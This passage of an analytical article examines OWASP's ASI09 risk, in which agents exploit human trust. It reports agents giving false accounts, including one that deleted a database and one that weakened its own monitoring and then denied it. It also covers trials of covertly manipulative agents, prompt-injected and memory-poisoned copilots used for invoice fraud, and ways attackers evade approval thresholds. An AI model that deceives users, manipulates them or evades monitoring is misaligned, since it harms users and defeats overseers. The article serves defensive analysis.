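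Agents have also given false accounts without an attacker's involvement. Replit's agent gave false reports after it deleted the database, and in October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied it. These cases show that people can't trust an agent's account of its actions without checking it, but they don't show that a criminal can plant a false account and profit from it.

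The public record therefore supports the separate steps of ASI09 better than the full attack. Attackers have injected instructions into agents and corrupted their memories, and agents have given people false accounts. None of these cases documents a loss in which an attacker fed a falsehood to an agent and an employee believed it and acted on it. The tracing problem may explain some of the gap, since a company that suffered such a fraud could easily blame the employee, but we can't infer from it how many such frauds there have been.

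### An experiment with manipulative assistants

Experiments can at least test whether agents could exploit people's trust. The older research concerns over-reliance. Snyk cites a 1997 review by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, which found that people accept the output of automated aids even when they have evidence that would reveal the error. Those aids were wrong by accident, so assessing ASI09 also requires evidence about assistants that push people towards a bad choice.

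Sahand Sabour and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a randomised trial with 233 participants. Each participant discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden objective and covertly steered people towards it. A third agent had the same kind of hidden objective and also a set of explicit psychological tactics. The researchers compared participants' preferences before and after the conversation and recorded how many had shifted towards harmful options:

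| Agent | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with explicit tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Compared with the neutral group, the manipulative agent raised the share of participants who moved towards a harmful option by 26.5 percentage points for financial decisions and 29.5 points for emotional ones. More than a third of the neutral group also moved towards a harmful financial option, so without that comparison the study would have greatly overstated the manipulation's effect.

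The list of tactics made no visible difference. Each group had so few participants that the small gaps between the two manipulative agents could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't prove that tactics are useless. It does suggest that an attacker wouldn't need expertise in psychology, because giving the model a hidden goal was enough.

The trial covers only the second half of an attack through a workplace agent, the manipulation itself, because the researchers built their agents to manipulate. A criminal would first have to take control of a company's copilot, or of something it reads, and keep that control long enough to influence a payment. The trial provides no evidence of how often that succeeds.

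The persuasion was also different. Sabour's participants chose between options on which an adviser could reasonably have an opinion, whereas the finance operator is told as fact that someone has completed a check. That may be more dangerous, because the operator has no argument to resist and has already seen months of accurate statements. But the operator also has a written policy, perhaps a second approver, and a job to lose, all of which participants in a short study lack. A trial closer to ASI09 would show finance staff a false verification in software they already use and count how many phoned to check it.

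## The safeguards OWASP recommends and how they have fared

OWASP lists nine safeguards under ASI09. Velida, who built a chat agent for personal health data, quotes all nine and compares the agent with each. Some change what the user sees, and the rest change what the company records, checks and teaches. The nine go further than Playbook 5 against the invoice fraud because they include a software check on where the agent's information came from.

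### What the user sees

OWASP asks for several approval steps, or a human in the loop, before an agent reads extra sensitive data or does something risky. This should prevent one casual prompt from leading directly to an irreversible transfer. But a second step helps only if it brings in new information. For example, if the copilot has reported a telephone check that never happened, the finance operator will confirm an "Are you sure?" prompt, but the fraud will probably fail if a second employee has to phone the supplier.

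OWASP recommends that software block network calls and changes to data while the user views a preview, and show a badge with the source of the information and the expected effects. This stops "consent laundering", in which opening the preview triggers the action. This safeguard is probably the easiest of the nine to test, because an engineer can open every preview and check whether anything happened. Velida's agent would pass this test automatically because its 12 tools can only read data, but it can still give its owner bad diet advice.

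Language models tend to use the same tone for a figure they looked up and a figure they made up. OWASP therefore recommends cues such as "low certainty" or "unverified source", along with closer human oversight as the risk rises. An "unverified source" label beside the account number might have protected the clerk from the invoice fraud, provided that ordinary code produced the label. If the copilot wrote its own labels, the hidden instruction could make it write "verified". Snyk warns that reassuring cues, such as a "Low" risk label or a green tick, can imply a guarantee that doesn't exist.

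To counter fake explainability, OWASP asks for a plain-language risk summary that the model did not write. For a payment, ordinary code could fill in a template: "This payment goes to an account the company has never paid. The call log shows no call to the supplier." *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, a paraphrase of the entry by the training company SecureFlag, has a separate rule against treating the model's explanation as a guarantee of safety.

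Alongside the summary, OWASP recommends a way to report suspicious or manipulative behaviour, which should trigger an automated review or temporarily lock some of the agent's capabilities. This doesn't help a clerk who has no suspicions, but it can protect colleagues if one employee recognises a phishing link and the lock takes effect before anyone else sees it.

The last interface safeguard covers presentation. OWASP suggests red borders or banners for high-risk recommendations, periodic reminders of the agent's limits, and avoiding persuasive or emotionally manipulative language in safety-critical steps. Velida gave the health agent no human name or face, and told it to report an average step count without congratulating the user. These measures are sensible for an honest agent, but an attacker who controls the agent's output won't follow them. Banning obvious tactics may not be enough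 either, since explicit tactics made no visible difference in the trial by Sabour and colleagues.

### What the company records and checks

Tamper-proof logs of users' queries and the agent's actions address the tracing problem if they also include the agent's answers. Velida's agent saves its answers and the names of the tools it used, but an administrator could alter those records. Velida recommends storage that permits no changes.

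Provenance is a verifiable record of where information came from and whether anyone altered it. OWASP wants developers to attach a source, a time and an integrity hash to every recommendation and piece of outside data. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, so altered data produces a different code. Software should then block any action that lacks trusted provenance.

This is the most promising of the nine safeguards against the fraud that used the copilot's memory. The supposed telephone confirmation came from an outsider's document, so software that accepts confirmations only from the company's call log would reject it, however convincing the copilot's report is. But a statement can have good provenance and still be false, as when a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends a false account number from the supplier's real address. The block also works only on payments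 that pass through the software, so it wouldn't stop a clerk from typing the number into the bank's website.

OWASP recommends two kinds of monitoring. Behaviour monitoring looks for exposed sensitive data and for risky actions over time. SecureFlag's version includes requests for passwords and repeated pressure to act urgently, which are closer to signs of manipulation. Plan-divergence detection compares the agent's steps with an approved workflow and raises an alert when the agent skips a check or combines tools in an unusual way.

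Velida gives a simple example of the second kind. If the health agent states a specific figure without calling any tool, it almost certainly invented it. In the payment fraud, the copilot's steps might look normal because it consulted the policy and its memory. An alert would work if the approved workflow included a search of the call log, because the copilot never searched it.

Two of the nine safeguards include training for the people who oversee agents. Velida considers a formal training programme excessive for a personal project. The agent also lacks a report button, automated alerts and confidence labels. Most of the safeguards it does have are easy to build, such as a permanent disclaimer and a list of the tools behind each answer.

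### Playbook 5 and ASI09 disagree about explanations

In Playbook 5, OWASP recommends AI-written explanations to help reviewers decide faster. But in ASI09, published in the same month as the current threat list, it warns that agents can fabricate convincing explanations.

The best argument for the playbook is that a short note can show a reviewer with a hundred expense claims, and no time to read every receipt, what to check. A note that a hotel bill exceeds the company's limit by £60 directs the reviewer to the right line. Without it, the reviewer may approve the claim unread, or reject a good claim out of caution. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) addresses the second problem, starting from the hypothesis that explanations given when a person's trust is low will reduce unwarranted rejections without an equal rise in over-reliance.

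The case for ASI09 is that the explanation a reviewer reads comes from the system they are supposed to check. Anthropic faced this problem with "auto mode" in Claude Code, its coding agent, where a second model, instead of the user, decides whether the agent may run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own prose, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic let it see the agent's messages and the tools' output, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. That result concerns a model, but a hurried human reviewer reading the agent's justification is in a similar position.

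Experiments with people also support the warning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources worked better as a safeguard because they reduced reliance on wrong answers, although they increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but an attacker may not make that mistake.

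Part of the reason may be that people don't examine explanations closely. *Adjust for Trust* summarises earlier research in which people believed long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that people may also over-rely on an AI system's output to avoid responsibility for a decision, and a better explanation would not change that motive.

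The two pieces of advice are compatible if the reviewer uses the explanation to find what to check and gets the facts from another source. For example, the AI system can point to the hotel bill, which the reviewer then reads. For a payment, ordinary code should show the account number, whether the company has paid it before and whether anyone phoned the supplier. A reviewer who could not decide without the AI's explanation is relying on it too much. This arrangement saves less time than Playbook 5 promises, because the reviewer still has to check the facts. For a £12 taxi fare, a company might reasonably accept the explanation alone and bear the occasional loss.

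### Warnings help some people notice

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how well warnings worked against agents they had deliberately compromised. They recruited 303 people online and gave each person three of nine tasks. In one task, participants chose a job candidate with the help of an agent that had been biased by a hidden instruction in a CV. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

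Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Of those who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% reported noticing something unusual. The share was 20% among those who saw a reminder beside every answer, and 25% among those who got an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced suspicious output.

These numbers are rough. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people each, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. On either count, the difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance. Every group got a warning, so the trial can't show whether the opening notice helped. Only 24% of the people who got the opening notice remembered seeing it.

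The alert's effect varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Noticed with opening notice | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much effort checking takes. A person can reread a letter in a moment, but checking an itinerary or an email's authenticity takes longer. By the same reasoning, an alert in the invoice fraud would help more if it came with the supplier's recorded account number. However, the percentages for the alert may rest on only about 20 people per task, so the ranking of tasks is uncertain.

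People who missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts. One said the alerts had improved their "overall sense of safety". They apparently took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

The interrupting alert also works only if software can detect suspicious output. If a company's software can detect that an account number is wrong, withholding the number is better than showing it with a warning. Alerts make more sense when there are grounds for doubt but no proof, such as when an account is new. The trial didn't test graded labels such as "low certainty", so it doesn't directly support that part of OWASP's advice.

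Training that only tells staff agents are risky may achieve little. Participants who described themselves as vigilant before the trial noticed attacks no more often than the others. Participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Li and colleagues suggest practice with simulated attacks. Over 90% of participants who noticed an attack after a reminder or alert said they would be more careful in future, but the researchers didn't test whether that intention lasted.

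### How often people approve

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on approvals. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of plans, which describe a whole piece of work before the agent starts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful user would approve 97% of all requests. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike its design, not because they have spotted a danger.

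Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

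The testers' own code was not at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a real project. Those who reached 50 requests may also have already been quicker to click through them. Anthropic used the results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, the refusal rate was only 13.6%, so these biases would have to be very large for per-action approval to work as a main defence.

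Other research supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't tell the user what would happen. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

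Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. It is a good substitute for a tired person reviewing commands, but it does little about ASI09's central problem because it doesn't check what people do on an agent's advice. If the copilot gives the clerk a false account number and the clerk pays through the bank's website, auto mode has no dangerous command to block. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

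### Choosing which actions need approval

The choice of which actions need approval matters because a reviewer's attention is limited. Suppose a reviewer has 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, a day for approvals. If 200 actions need approval, the reviewer has 10 seconds for each, which is enough to read the copilot's summary. If only 10 do, there are 200 seconds for each, which is enough to phone the supplier.

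Now suppose that one of the day's 200 payments is fraudulent, and that a reviewer catches a fraud 10% of the time with a 10-second look and 90% of the time with a 200-second check. A reviewer who glances at every payment has a 10% chance of catching the fraud. If software instead selects the ten payments it rates riskiest for a full check and lets the rest through, the chance is 90% multiplied by the probability that the fraud is among the ten. The second method is better whenever that probability exceeds one in nine, so even fairly poor software would improve on glancing at every payment.

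That calculation assumes the attacker doesn't know how the software sorts payments. If payments under £1,000 need no approval, an attacker who knows this can send invoices for £990. The fraud will then never be among the ten, and the chance of catching it falls from 10% to zero. An action wrongly classed as low-risk doesn't get even the weak check.

The sorting should therefore depend on facts that an attacker can't easily change, such as whether the company has paid the account before, not on the copilot's description of the payment. It should also depend on whether anyone can undo the action. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that users care about this and about whether the action matches what they wanted. A company could also use two of its ten checks on random payments from the low-risk group. This would catch any single fraud only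 about 1% of the time, but it would eventually catch an attacker who kept sending £990 invoices.

Sorting errors happen in practice. In an early test, Claude Code's auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, one user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change didn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

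### Adoption and criticism

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* matches the entries to features of Microsoft's products. For ASI09 it names data-security and compliance controls, which prevent leaks of sensitive data and detect risky or non-compliant interactions. These controls suit the part of OWASP's definition about extracting sensitive information, but they address bad advice much less directly. A criminal's account number isn't the company's confidential data, so a filter for leaks isn't designed to stop it. A customer who treated the mapping as a checklist could mark ASI09 as covered and still be vulnerable to the invoice fraud.

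FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, also links to ASI09 from its AI Governance Framework, but the link isn't evidence that banks have adopted the nine safeguards.

Researchers have had trouble applying ASI09. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as agents trusting unverified inputs too much or bypassing human confirmation, which moves the misplaced trust from the person to the agent. An audit based on that definition could miss cases where an agent misled a person into confirming an action. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), a test of protections for coding agents, leaves ASI09 out because a researcher working alone can't reliably simulate being deceived by their own agent.

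Incident records don't yet show whether the safeguards work. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports. In 36 of them, a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of those led to real harm. This category doesn't require an attacker, so it includes ordinary mistakes. For 390 of the 487, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed. Successful safeguards also seldom make the news, so even complete reports of failures would give a distorted picture.

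The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises OWASP's AI lists more generally. It credits them with turning scattered research into accessible categories, but finds that they lack detail on how attacks appear and are hard to translate into working controls. Cisco was promoting its own framework, though one of its employees also sat on the Top 10's review board. OWASP calls the Top 10 a "clear starting point" and leaves much of the technical detail to its longer guides. That is a fair answer for entries such as tool misuse, which those guides cover at length. It is less convincing for ASI09, because the playbook OWASP assigns to human manipulation is mostly about managing reviewers' workload.
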